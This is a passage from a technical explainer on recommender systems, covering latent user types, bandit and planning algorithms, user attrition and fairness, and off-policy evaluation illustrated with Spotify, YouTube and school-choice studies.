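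In the second test, 5,000 simulated visitors spent a day among ten sights. The team capped the number of people at each sight, and the belief planner moved visitors from two overcrowded sights to a third that had spare capacity. Finding this plan required solving more than a thousand planning problems with hidden visitor types, which took less than an hour.

These visitors all behaved as the model assumes and used the guide. In a real city, many people would not use the guide, and how many of them are at a sight would change with the weather. De Nijs and colleagues leave this for future work and point out that the guide might not be able to measure how crowded a sight is.

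### When ordinary suggestions teach enough

Posterior sampling can still learn the type without ever asking, as long as its usual suggestions provide evidence. Gimelfarb and Kim (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions*, give conditions that guarantee this. They call an action informative in a given state if the responses to it have different probabilities under any two parameter values. Besides a technical condition on the best policies, the guarantee has two requirements:

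- In at least one state, the best action for every parameter value is informative.
- The system keeps returning to that state, whichever values it draws.

One of their examples is a queue with an unknown arrival rate, where the manager can't count arrivals while the entrance is closed. Opening the entrance is best whenever the queue is empty, whatever the arrival rate, so the manager keeps collecting evidence despite sometimes closing the entrance.

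Under these conditions, the chance of drawing a wrong value falls exponentially, and the total regret never exceeds a fixed amount. The two-item example meets the conditions because both items are informative. Even with this guarantee, the average regret of posterior sampling in the example approaches about 3.4 thumbs-ups as the visit gets longer, more than five times the 0.6 that a guide loses in total by asking first.

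The travel app fails the first requirement because it suggests only the park when it estimates that museums are very tiring. A city guide that makes no suggestions when it draws an unresponsive visitor also fails. Its designers could fix this by requiring at least one suggestion every morning at the hotel, provided that different types of visitors respond differently to that suggestion.

### Learning the types from many users

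The Melbourne guide takes its types as given. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same two-stage approach for bandits, in which a system first learns the types from old data and then works out online which type a new user belongs to. If the types are exactly right, regret after n steps grows like √(mn) for m types, ignoring logarithms. Without the types it would grow like √(Kn) for K items, which is 15 times larger with five types and 1,124 films.

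If the types' average ratings are wrong by up to 0.05 stars, the bound rises by up to 0.1 stars per recommendation, however many recommendations are made. Hong and colleagues tested a version of posterior sampling that also treats the average ratings as uncertain and keeps correcting them for each user. In a simulation based on film ratings, it ended up with the best recommendations of all the methods. Its advantage was especially large among the worst-served 10% of users, who probably resembled their assigned type the least. In a second simulation with badly estimated types, the worst-served 10% got better recommendations from algorithms that ignored types than from those that relied on them.

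People of the same type may also use rating scales differently. One art lover gives galleries 5 stars and gardens 4, while another gives them 3 and 2. A model that requires equal averages within a type would have to put these two people in separate types. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) instead defines a type by the order in which its members rank the items. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) shows that knowing only each type's favourite item improves the regret bound if there are fewer types than items.

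A visitor's type can also change, for example when children join an art lover for the afternoon. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the posterior at every step for the chance of a switch. If the guide is 90% sure of type A, and visitors have a 10% chance of switching between two types at each step, it starts the next step 82% sure of type A. This method keeps everything it has learned about each type, unlike the methods for drifting tastes that discard old data.

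Without past data, the system has to learn users' types while serving them. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Online Regret for Context-Lumpable Bandits*, consider K items and S users in r unknown groups with identical tastes. Learning about each user separately gives a regret of order √(SKT) over T recommendations in total. Their algorithm achieves √(r(S + K)T), the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 users, 1,000 items and ten groups, this rate is 9.5 times smaller than √(SKT).

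The algorithm tries random items on each user and keeps a list of results that look promising, without working out who belongs to which group. It then tests the item with the highest estimate on everyone and crosses off the results of all users for whom that item is good enough. Because everyone in a group has the same tastes, each test removes at least one whole group from the list, so r groups need at most r tests at each level of accuracy.

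Small groups get worse recommendations in the meantime. With ten groups, the guaranteed error for a group that makes up 1% of users is ten times as large as for a group that makes up 10%. Halving the error takes about four times as many recommendations, so the small group needs roughly a hundred times as many to reach the same accuracy. This hardly affects the total regret, because the small group receives few of the recommendations. The constants are also so large that, in the example with 10,000 users, the first phase alone would last about 10¹⁸ recommendations. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how fast regret grows, but not for predicting how a real service would perform.

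*Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (Karzand and Bresler, 2025) assumes that users and items each belong to types. Each user sees an item at most once, so the system has to keep introducing new items even after it finds one the user likes. Regret is the number of disliked recommendations per user. The best achievable regret passes through up to five phases, depending on the numbers of users, user types and item types.

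During the first phase, the *cold start*, the system can do little better than guess. Up to logarithmic factors, this phase ends at whichever of two points comes first:

- After about log₂(number of user types) recommendations per user, the system can tell which users are alike.
- After about (number of item types)/(number of users) recommendations per user, it has seen enough items to find some that are alike.

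With 3,000 user types, comparing users takes about 12 recommendations per user. With a million item types and ten million users, comparing items takes only about one round, because many users can rate the same new item at once. A large service can therefore start quickly by comparing items, while a small one may have to compare users.

In an intermediate phase, the best algorithm uses similarity between users and similarity between items. If one user likes an item, the system recommends other items of the same type to everyone of that user's type. Over short periods, the system should leave some item types unexplored, because a user needs only enough liked items to fill the time available. Karzand and Bresler prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Their model assumes that users never respond inconsistently and that every user type likes a random half of the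 item types. Real groups share many tastes, so they are harder to tell apart, but confusing them does less harm.

### Who gets the second-best sight

The capacity plan in the gallery example always gives type A its favourite sight and never gives type B its favourite, however often type-B visitors return. Sending more of them to the gallery would lower the total, because a place there is worth 0.4 more than the garden to type A and only 0.3 more to type B. De Nijs and colleagues warn that their planner may systematically give one type worse recommendations to satisfy the limits, and they propose to study the trade-off in future work.

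In this example, fairness would reduce the total reward only slightly. A lottery that gives everyone a 60% chance of a gallery place raises type B's average reward from 0.5 to 0.68 and lowers type A's from 0.9 to 0.74. The total falls from 74 to 71.6, about 3%. Requiring type B to average at least 0.6 would lower the total by only 1.3. The designers would have to add such a rule, since the planner maximises only the total. For places with limited room, such as restaurants, the review *Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism* (2025) describes another approach that adjusts people's recommendation lists over several rounds.

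Any such rule is harder to apply when the guide doesn't know visitors' types. If the guide wrongly labels a visitor type B, it recommends the garden and may never make the suggestion that would correct the mistake.

A study of school choice provides some evidence from real people. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) worked with New York City's public schools, where a central system matches pupils to more than 900 high school programmes. They wanted to recommend strong nearby programmes to pupils who were very likely to be admitted, but the chance of admission falls if many pupils follow the same advice.

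The team simulated this with the previous year's applications, assuming that 20% of pupils would add a recommended programme to the top of their list. They compared two methods that cap the number of recommendations for each programme against recommending every suitable programme to every eligible pupil. One method sends as many recommendations as the caps allow. The other also spreads them over as many pupils as possible, by giving less weight to each additional recommendation for the same pupil.

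| Method | Recommendations | Pupils who received any | Accepted, of those who applied to a recommended programme | Pupils matched to a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, spread widely | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

Crowding hurt pupils with the fewest options most. Without caps, 51.6% of pupils with a single suitable programme got in when they applied to it, compared with 91.3% of those with five or more. With caps and spreading, these rates rose to 76.2% and 95.8%. The fairer method also produced the most matches, because a second recommendation adds little for a pupil who can attend only one school. A city guide could use the same principle when visitors gain more from seeing one favourite sight than from seeing a second.

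The team then ran a randomised trial during the 2025–26 admissions round, with much stricter caps. Of 444 pupils whose families received emailed recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme. In the control group of 822, 10.5% applied to a programme that the method would have recommended to them. Such programmes eventually took in 5.6% of the first group and 3.3% of the control group, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. No recommended programme rejected a pupil who had received recommendations, but a trial of this size could hardly have caused much crowding.

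## Users who leave and do not come back

The models so far let a recommender recover from its mistakes. A bored viewer regains interest, and a visitor who went to the wrong gallery can go to the garden next. But some people respond to a bad recommendation by cancelling the subscription or deleting the app. Osband and Van Roy use a small example, "heaven and hell", to show why this is hard for a learning algorithm. An agent starts in one state and has two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other to a state that gives no reward. The agent can never leave either state, and it doesn't know which action is which.

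If both possibilities are equally likely, every algorithm chooses wrongly half the time and then loses the whole reward, so its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2. More data can't help, because the only informative observation comes after the choice. Prior knowledge can reduce the expected regret, but it still grows linearly with T. For example, an agent that chooses correctly nine times out of ten has an expected regret of T/10.

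### What the standard theorems assume about mistakes

*REGAL* (2012), a paper on optimistic learning, concludes that no regret guarantee is possible for MDPs in general, because the agent may enter a state from which it cannot reach the rewarding ones. Theorists therefore restrict the MDPs they study. The strictest common assumption is that every policy eventually leads from any state to any other, and the loosest is the weakly communicating assumption behind the city guide's guarantee. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a more general requirement, *recoverability*: switching to the best policy at any time must regain most of the value, and the value lost in recovering from mistakes must shrink over time. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) does not assume that the whole MDP is weakly communicating, but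 the agent must still start in a part of it where the states are reachable from one another.

These assumptions exclude a user who would stay for good under one policy and leave for good under another. They allow a user who eventually leaves whatever the system does, but the guarantee is then uninformative. Every policy ends with the user gone, so the best long-run average reward is zero, and even a system that drives everyone away on the first day has no regret.

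Some analyses avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with the best policy from the agent's current state onwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent in hell then counts as successful, because every action there earns the same reward. A small regret bound of either kind is no evidence that a system avoids irreversible harm to a user.

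### Departing bandits

A service with many users can still learn from those who have left, because later users may resemble them. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures regret over users instead of steps. Users arrive one at a time, and each belongs to a hidden type. A user of type x clicks on a recommended category a with probability P(a, x) and then gets another recommendation. If the user doesn't click, they leave for good with probability Λ(a, x). The regret after T users is T times the expected number of clicks per user under the best policy, minus the number of clicks the system received.

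A system that chooses stories only by click rate can do badly even if all users are alike. Suppose readers click on 50% of celebrity stories and leave after half of the ones they skip. They click on 40% of science stories and leave after a fifth of the ones they skip. If P is the probability of a click and Λ the probability of leaving after a skip, a reader who always gets the same category clicks P/(Λ(1 − P)) times on average, which is 2 for celebrity stories and 3.3 for science. A system that maximizes click rate shows celebrity stories and loses an average of 1.3 clicks on every new reader, however many readers it has observed.

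With several types, one fixed category may not be the best policy. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example in which users leave the first time they don't click:

| | Type x | Type y |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Clicks on category 2 | 40% | 39% |
| Share of users | 40% | 60% |

Always recommending category 1 earns 0.633 clicks per user, compared with 0.650 for category 2. The best policy recommends category 2 six times and then switches to category 1. Type x is slightly more likely to click on category 2, so six clicks in a row raise the probability that the user is type x from 40% to 44%, which is enough to justify the switch. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users if the system always recommends the same category.

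The loss is tiny in this case, though. Switching adds about 17 clicks per million users, because fewer than four users in a thousand stay for a seventh recommendation.

For two types and two categories, Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the regret can be Õ(√T), meaning that it grows like √T apart from logarithmic factors. The proof has four steps:

1. A user who is still there has clicked every time, so the system's belief about their type follows a single path for each policy. This gives a simple formula for the expected number of clicks.
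2. The formula shows that some best policy recommends one category a certain number of times, possibly zero, and the other from then on.
3. The chance that a user stays for more than H recommendations shrinks exponentially with H. The system can therefore ignore switches later than about log T, which leaves only 2H + 2 policies to compare.
4. The system treats each of these policies as an arm of a bandit and each user as one round. It always applies the policy with the highest optimistic estimate.

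Step 4 needs a larger exploration bonus than usual because a few users click for a very long time. With a million users and the click rates in the table, the system must try a policy on about 109,000 users before the policy's bonus falls below one click, although the best policy earns only 0.65 clicks. The theorem doesn't cover users who sometimes stay after an item they dislike. The system's beliefs about them would branch, and the formula in step 1 would no longer hold.

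### One list for everybody

Privacy rules can prevent a service from recognising returning users, so it knows only what groups of people like. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models this situation. The system knows what share of users belongs to each type and how likely each type is to like each category, but not the current visitor's type. The visitor leaves at the first dislike, and the system tries to maximise the expected number of likes.

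A visitor gets another recommendation only after liking every previous one, so a policy is a list of categories that is the same for every visitor. Visitors differ only in how far down the list they get. The system's estimate of a visitor's type becomes more certain as the session goes on, because visitors of other types leave earlier.

In one of Keinan and Ben-Porat's examples, half the visitors belong to each type:

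| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likes category 1 | 95% | 10% |
| Likes category 2 | 79% | 81% |

A myopic policy always recommends category 2, which 80% of visitors like, and earns 4.01 likes per visitor. Always recommending category 1 earns 9.56, because a type-1 visitor gives 0.95/0.05 = 19 likes on average before leaving. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the best policy can outperform the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor.

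They also prove that the best policy stops exploring after finitely many recommendations and then repeats one category. The theorem requires that any two types differ in how much they like each category, that each type has a single favourite, and that no type likes anything with certainty. Let c be the smallest of these margins. While the system is unsure of the type, each like under the best policy raises the expected number of future likes by at least a fixed amount. This expected number can never exceed (1 − c)/c, so the uncertain phase must end. Once the probability of one type is within c²/4 of certainty, that type's favourite is the best choice, because learning more is worth less than the immediate loss from recommending another category. The system must become uncertain again before it can be nearly certain of a different type, so the recommended category can change only finitely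 often.

The proof's limit on the length of the uncertain phase is very loose. In the example, where c is 0.02, it allows 1.2 billion recommendations, although the best policy never changes category. In simulations with ten categories, average uncertainty fell roughly exponentially with the number of recommendations.

To find the best list, Keinan and Ben-Porat use *branch and bound*, which builds lists one category at a time and drops beginnings that cannot lead to the best result. For each beginning, it calculates two values:

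- an upper limit, the expected likes if the system learned the visitor's type immediately afterwards;
- a lower limit, the expected likes if it repeated the best single category from then on.

In the example, repeating category 1 from the start gives 9.56. A list that begins with category 2 twice can give at most 8.77, even with perfect knowledge afterwards, so the algorithm discards every such list. After two steps, only lists that begin with category 1 twice remain.

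The tests compared the running time of branch and bound with that of SARSOP, the general solver that de Nijs and colleagues had also used. Both methods find the best policy to the same precision. Branch and bound was faster when there were at least as many types as categories, and slower when categories greatly outnumbered types. It was also faster on instances built from a million MovieLens ratings. Those instances used the average rating within a group, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the chance that a visitor likes a film and stays. The ratings contain no departures, so the tests don't show whether people leave in this way.

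### Newsletters, shopping sessions and lists

A newsletter can lose readers by sending too many emails. In *Learning with Abandonment*, Johari and Schmit (2018) assume that each reader has a hidden limit and unsubscribes for good as soon as the newsletter exceeds it. They prove that the best policy is to send a constant number of emails from the start, rather than to start low and increase the number gradually. The best number is the x that maximises r(x)(1 − F(x)), where r(x) is the reward from sending x emails and F(x) is the share of readers whose limit is below x.

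Suppose it is best to send five emails a week to readers who have tolerated three. Starting with three then gains nothing, because readers with a limit below three leave whether they get three or five, and five is already better for all the others in the first week.

If readers' limits are spread evenly between zero and ten emails a week and each email is worth the same, sending five earns the most, even though half the readers leave immediately. Sending three would keep 70% of them but earn 16% less. The sender has no reason to learn an individual's limit, because it can only find the limit by losing the reader. Learning becomes worthwhile if annoyed readers sometimes stay. The sender then does best by experimenting until it is confident enough and settling on a constant number.

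A sender that doesn't know F can learn it from successive readers. Johari and Schmit treat a small number of levels as the arms of a bandit and obtain a regret of order √(n log n) over n readers. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) adds feedback from users and notes that those who have left the platform provide no reliable information about their limits. Estimates based on the remaining users could therefore overstate people's tolerance.

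Shoppers who end a session may return the next day, so a wrong guess is less costly. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation*, built a planner for a large shopping app that takes into account the chance that each item makes the user quit. The expected number of clicks from step t onwards is

V(t) = the maximum over items a of [click rate of a + (1 − quit probability of a) · V(t + 1)].

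Suppose a user who stays is expected to make 0.5 more clicks. Showing an item with a click rate of 8% and a quit probability of 5% then yields 0.555 expected clicks, compared with 0.5 for an item with a click rate of 10% and a quit probability of 20%. The planner has to estimate quit probabilities from batches of items, because the data don't show which item in the last batch made the user leave.

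In the offline evaluation, the planner was predicted to get 2.3 times as many clicks over 20 planned steps as a greedy ranking. In a one-week live test, users clicked 7.6% more and looked at 5.9% more items. The offline figure used the same estimated probabilities as the planner, so any errors that favoured the plan also inflated its score.

Wang and Tulabandhula (2019), in *Thompson Sampling for a Fatigue-aware Online Recommendation System*, consider a list of messages that a user reads from top to bottom. After each message that doesn't interest them, the user leaves the platform with probability p, in which case the platform incurs a penalty c. A message with value r and a chance u of being chosen belongs in the list only if ru is greater than cp(1 − u). With r = 1, c = 0.5 and p = 0.1, a message that fewer than 4.8% of users would choose should not be sent, even if there is nothing else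 to send. Their version of Thompson sampling has a regret bound of order N²√(NT log T) for N messages. An earlier optimistic algorithm by Cao and Sun has a better bound, N√(T log T), but Thompson sampling earned more in the simulations.

### Who bears the cost

In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, the best policy gives type-1 visitors 19 likes each and type-2 visitors 0.11. The myopic policy would have given them 3.76 and 4.26. Nine out of ten type-2 visitors leave after the first recommendation, before the system has any evidence about them. Ben-Porat and colleagues' results imply that, for click rates arranged like these, one of the two fixed categories is always best, so the effect of the population shares is easy to calculate:

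| Share of type 1 | Best category | Average likes per visitor | Likes per type-2 visitor | Visitors who leave after one recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 15.2 | 0.11 | 22% |
| 50% | 1 | 9.6 | 0.11 | 48% |
| 25% | 1 | 4.8 | 0.11 | 69% |
| 20% | 2 | 4.2 | 4.26 | 19% |

The policy that is best on average loses type 2 visitors first when they are a 20% minority. It still loses them when they are three quarters of visitors, because the remaining quarter, type 1, stay so long. It recommends type 2's preferred category only when type 1 makes up less than about 21% of visitors.

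Even when nobody leaves, exploration can cause more regret for some groups than for others. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies groups that share some options. Suppose a film service operates in two countries with different catalogues. Both include a new genre that viewers rate 3.0 on average. The best alternative is rated 3.2 in country A and 3.3 in country B, and individual ratings vary by about a star around these averages. The service has to test the new genre to find out that it is worse. Each test lowers the expected rating by 0.2 stars in A and 0.3 in B, so the policy with the lowest total regret does nearly all of its testing in A.

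| Regret, as a multiple of log T | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country learns alone | 10 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Lowest total regret | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash bargaining | 7.8 | 3.3 | 11.1 |

Country A, which has the worse catalogue, gains nothing from sharing data, while country B learns from A's tests without running its own. A standard optimistic algorithm produces this result without any instruction to treat the groups differently. Its optimistic estimate for the new genre rises slowly between tests and reaches A's threshold of 3.2 before B's threshold of 3.3, so a viewer in A gets the next test, which lowers the estimate again. Baek and Farias prove that the same thing happens under every regret-optimal policy whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's.

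### Average regret as a yardstick

There are good reasons to judge a system by average regret. When counted over users, it includes everything the system would have earned from those it drove away, so it penalises careless exploration. It also accounts for future users, who benefit from what the system learned from earlier ones. In the film service example, the lowest-regret policy leaves neither country worse off than if each had learned alone, and reduces total regret by 40%.

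One objection to regret is that the policy it uses as a benchmark may itself drive users away. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, a system that always recommends category 1 has zero regret, because the best policy also loses nearly all type-2 visitors. A lottery that gives half the visitors category 2 would raise type 2's average from 0.11 likes to 2.19, but lower the overall average from 9.56 to 6.78. Its regret would grow by about 2.8 likes with every visitor, so it would look like a system that never learns. Regret also gives more weight to people who stay longer and assigns no value to anything that happens after they leave. It therefore counts leaving for a better service as a loss, and staying as a success even if the user later wishes they had left.

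Baek and Farias propose the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains compared with learning alone. In the film example, it moves 22% of the tests to country B and raises the total regret by 11%. They prove that, with G groups, it achieves at least on the order of 1/√G of the lowest-regret policy's regret reduction. In a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with patients grouped by race and age, it balanced the gains across groups with a small increase in total regret. But it can't be applied directly when users' types are hidden, because it requires knowing each person's group.

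Asking visitors for their type would help both types in Keinan and Ben-Porat's example. If every visitor answered truthfully and stayed, the average would rise from 9.56 to 11.63 likes, and type 2 would get 4.26. Asking would still raise the average if the question drove away fewer than about 18% of visitors.

Plaut and colleagues propose that the system ask a mentor what they would do in the current situation. For a recommender, the mentor could be a human editor. The system asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

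The guarantee weakens when situations differ in many ways. When n numbers describe a situation, the regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so halving the average loss takes 16 times as many steps with one number and about 4,000 times as many with five. The system also learns only to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor is an editor who drives away the same minority, the system would learn that habit, and this would not add to its regret.

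## Adverts and podcasts: learning long-run policies from logged data

Companies rarely let a new learning algorithm experiment freely on their customers, because its early recommendations may be poor and some people will leave. They can learn instead from the logs of their existing systems. Unlike the passive data behind the city guide, these logs record what each system recommended to whom and how people responded. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such a log to estimate how a different policy would perform.

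### Clicks per visit and clicks per visitor

Theocharous and colleagues illustrate the choice of goal with BMW's website. A greedy policy immediately offers every visitor a discount on a car, and visitors either accept it or leave. A long-run policy first shows an attractive finance offer, then a good deal on servicing, and finally the discount.

Suppose each policy serves 1,000 people. Under the greedy policy they make one visit each and click 50 times in total. Under the patient policy they make three visits each and click 90 times in total. The greedy policy has the higher *click-through rate* (clicks per visit), at 5% against 3%. The patient policy has the higher *lifetime value*, which Theocharous and colleagues define as clicks per visitor, at 9% against 5%.

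One study compared immediate and long-run goals on data from a bank's month-long campaign, which had seven offers and about 200,000 visits. The greedy method predicted the chance of an immediate click. The long-run method, fitted Q iteration, predicted the immediate click plus a discounted estimate of clicks from later visits. On the logged data, each method did best on the measure it was designed for. However, only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so planning ahead could help only a little.

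### Reweighting old data

Suppose a website has been choosing between two adverts with equal probability. A new policy would show each user the advert that suits them with 90% probability and the other with 10%. *Importance sampling* corrects for the difference between the policies by giving more weight to users who saw what the new policy would probably have shown them. The weight is the new policy's probability of showing the logged advert divided by the old policy's. Here it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the advert that suits the user and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the other.

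Over several visits the ratios multiply, so the estimate from one user is

(total clicks) × Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is a policy's probability of showing advert aₜ to a user in state sₜ, and the product runs over the user's visits. The average over all users is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average, if the old policy had some chance of showing every advert the new one might show.

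However, products of ratios quickly become extreme as the number of visits per user grows, as the table shows for the example. The last column is roughly the number of users the company would have to serve with the new policy to get an equally precise estimate.

| Visits per user | Users who saw the suitable advert every time | Weight of each such user | What a log of 100,000 users is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
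| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 61,000 users |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19 | 8,400 users |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 357 | 710 users |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 127,000 | 5 users |

The new policy would show 12% of users the suitable advert on all 20 visits. A log of 100,000 users probably contains nobody with that history, and if it contains one, that person dominates the estimate. Someone who saw the suitable advert on half of the visits has a weight of 0.00004. The estimate is therefore usually too low and occasionally far too high.

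Theocharous and colleagues mostly use a *per-step* form, which multiplies a click only by the ratios up to that visit:

Σ rₜ × (the product of the ratios for visits 1 to t).

Here rₜ is 1 if the user clicked on visit t and 0 otherwise. Later adverts cannot have caused an earlier click, so leaving out their ratios removes noise without adding bias. If a user saw the suitable advert first and the other one second, and clicked only the first time, that click has a weight of 1.8 instead of 0.36. But a click at the end of a long series is still weighted by the whole product of ratios, so the per-step form helps least with policies like BMW's patient one, whose rewards come late.

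### Deploying only what is likely to be better

Because the estimates are so noisy, the company needs to know how low the new policy's true performance might plausibly be. Theocharous and colleagues calculate a lower bound that should exceed the true value at most 5% of the time. They compare three ways of doing this:

- A *concentration inequality* makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. In simulations with a skewed distribution, its bound was never too high, but it was so cautious that a company would need a great deal of data to approve a good policy.
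- *Student's t-test* assumes that the average over users follows a bell curve. Its bound is the average minus a multiple of the standard error. It was too cautious with few users and approached the intended 5% error rate as the number grew.
- The *bootstrap* draws many new samples from the data to see how much the average varies. The version that the team used stayed close to 5% throughout, but it can exceed that rate.

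Suppose the current policy earns 0.10 clicks per user, and the log gives an estimate of 0.12 for a new policy. If the weighted clicks have a standard deviation of 1 and the log covers 1,000 users, the t-test's lower bound is about 0.07, so the company keeps the current policy. The log would have to cover about 6,800 users for the bound to reach 0.10.

This rule becomes unreliable if the company tests many policies on the same data. If it tests 20 policies that are all slightly worse than the current one, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Theocharous and colleagues therefore use one fifth of the data to choose a candidate policy and test only that policy, once, on the rest.

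They also limit how far the candidate can move from the running policy, by mixing the two in proportions that the data determine. In the two-advert example, a policy that is half random and half fixed on the suitable advert has ratios of only 1.5 and 0.5. A log of 100,000 users with 20 visits each is then equivalent to about 1,150 users instead of five. But the company can change its policy only in small steps.

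Repeating the procedure gives an algorithm called Daedalus. Each round has at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy below the required standard. These bounds add up to 100% after 20 rounds, which leaves no guarantee for the series as a whole. The team tested a variant that reuses old test data, which weakens the guarantee slightly, on a simulator built from a large company's website. With the bootstrap, this variant found improvements after as few as 50 simulated users. Users shown random adverts clicked on only 0.38% of them, so 50 users shown 20 adverts each would click about four times in total. A guarantee from so little data relies heavily on the bootstrap's approximation.

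All these bounds assume that future users will respond like past ones. For a hotel and entertainment company, the estimated click rate of one new policy fell from 10% to almost zero within days and then recovered. Theocharous and colleagues treated the hourly estimates as a time series and forecast the next value. The typical error was 0.025, compared with 0.036 from averaging all the past data. They had no lower bound for this case, and consider one infeasible without further assumptions about how users change.

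The safety test also covers only the average number of clicks, so a policy that drives away a minority of users passes if the remaining users click enough to make up for it.

### Podcasts that people return to

Spotify, the audio streaming service, wanted to plan over months, which makes the products of ratios too unstable to use. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes a system that avoids them. It estimates the effect of changing one recommendation today while the existing policy makes all the others, now and later. If these estimates are right, always choosing the recommendation with the highest value gives a policy at least as good as the existing one.

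The effect of one recommendation on months of listening is still tiny compared with the ordinary variation between people. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects someone's lifelong health. Their solution is to look only at the user's relationship with the recommended show. The state has three parts: the user's general tastes, the current context, such as the time of day, and a summary of how recently and how often the user has listened to each show. The reward is the number of days on which the user listens to a show, added up over all shows. The value of recommending a show is then

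(the increase in the chance of listening today) × (1 + the increase in future listening days if the user listens today).

Both factors compare what happens with what would have happened anyway. In an analysis of three shows, people who had recently listened often were the most likely to listen again, but many would have done so without a recommendation. The benefit of a recommendation was often greatest for people who listened only occasionally. Only offline evidence supported this part of the system, which recommends familiar shows.

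For shows that are new to the user, the formula is simpler, because people rarely find one particular new show unaided. The score becomes

(chance of listening now) × (1 + expected number of return days in the next two months).

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview and, if they tried it, would return to it on one day on average. They have a 6% chance of trying a history series and would return to it on five. The interview scores 0.20 and the series 0.36, so the system recommends the series. A system that maximised immediate listening would choose the interview.

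The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The existing system had some chance of recommending every eligible show to every kind of user.
- If the app does not recommend a show, which other show it recommends instead makes no difference to how much the user listens to the first.
- Once a user has listened to a show, it doesn't matter whether they found it through a recommendation or a search.
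- The user's tastes and history with a show contain everything relevant for predicting future listening to it.
- Users leave Spotify at a constant rate, whatever it recommends.

The third assumption lets Spotify learn from every discovery anywhere in the app, instead of only the few that came from one banner. In illustrative offline experiments, the structured model needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic method. The second and last assumptions are simplifications. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that a successful recommendation may replace other listening and that a poor one may make someone close the app. The model does not account for users leaving, as the models in the previous section do.

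The first live test used a banner on the app's home screen in twelve markets. Editors had picked between 3 and 74 shows per market, all original and exclusive to Spotify. Each user saw one recommended show that they had never tried, and the team followed their listening for 60 days. The control group's policy maximised the chance of listening immediately. For about 37% of users, all the policies chose the same show. Among the others, the long-run policy led to fewer first listens than the control policy, but users spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days. The median also rose by more than 80%, so the result isn't due to a few heavy listeners. The model predicted how often people would return almost exactly, which supports the assumption that how users find a show doesn't matter.

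Those figures cover only the recommended show. A second test measured podcast listening across the app. For nine weeks, Spotify placed a row of suggested shows, chosen from tens of thousands, near the top of the home screen and varied only the order. By the eighth week, users of the long-run policy were listening to 1.7% more total podcast minutes than the control group. Over the first six weeks, their listening to newly discovered shows was up 6.2%. The number of users with a lasting discovery, meaning a new show they had played on at least three days and for at least two hours, rose by 5.4%. The gain in total minutes took weeks to build up, so a short trial would have underestimated it.

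Going back to a show for weeks is better evidence that someone likes it than a single click. The published results do not include a measure of whether users were glad they spent their time that way.

### What the old system must have shown

YouTube had earlier used logs to train one of the systems that propose videos for its pages. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulation of ten items to show why such logs need correction. The rewards rise from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10, and the old policy shows the worst items most often. An algorithm that learns from that policy's log without correction chooses items 5 and 6 most often, about 14% of the time each, and item 10 only 5% of the time. When importance weights are used to correct for the old policy, the algorithm learns to choose item 10.

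A real system chooses from millions of videos and makes many recommendations to each user in a row, so Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20. These changes make the result slightly biased but much more stable. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%.

The live effects on viewing were small. The basic correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most popular ranks and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, with no significant change in watch time. A further correction, which accounted for users seeing several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that no test isolated the effect of planning ahead. The gains may therefore come from showing a better range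 of videos rather than from anticipating what users will do next.

Rawat also stresses that the method requires the old policy to have had some chance of showing every video that the new one might show. If the old policy showed a video to one user in a thousand, each of those users has a weight of 1,000 under a new policy that always shows it. If the old policy never showed the video, the log contains no responses to reweight.

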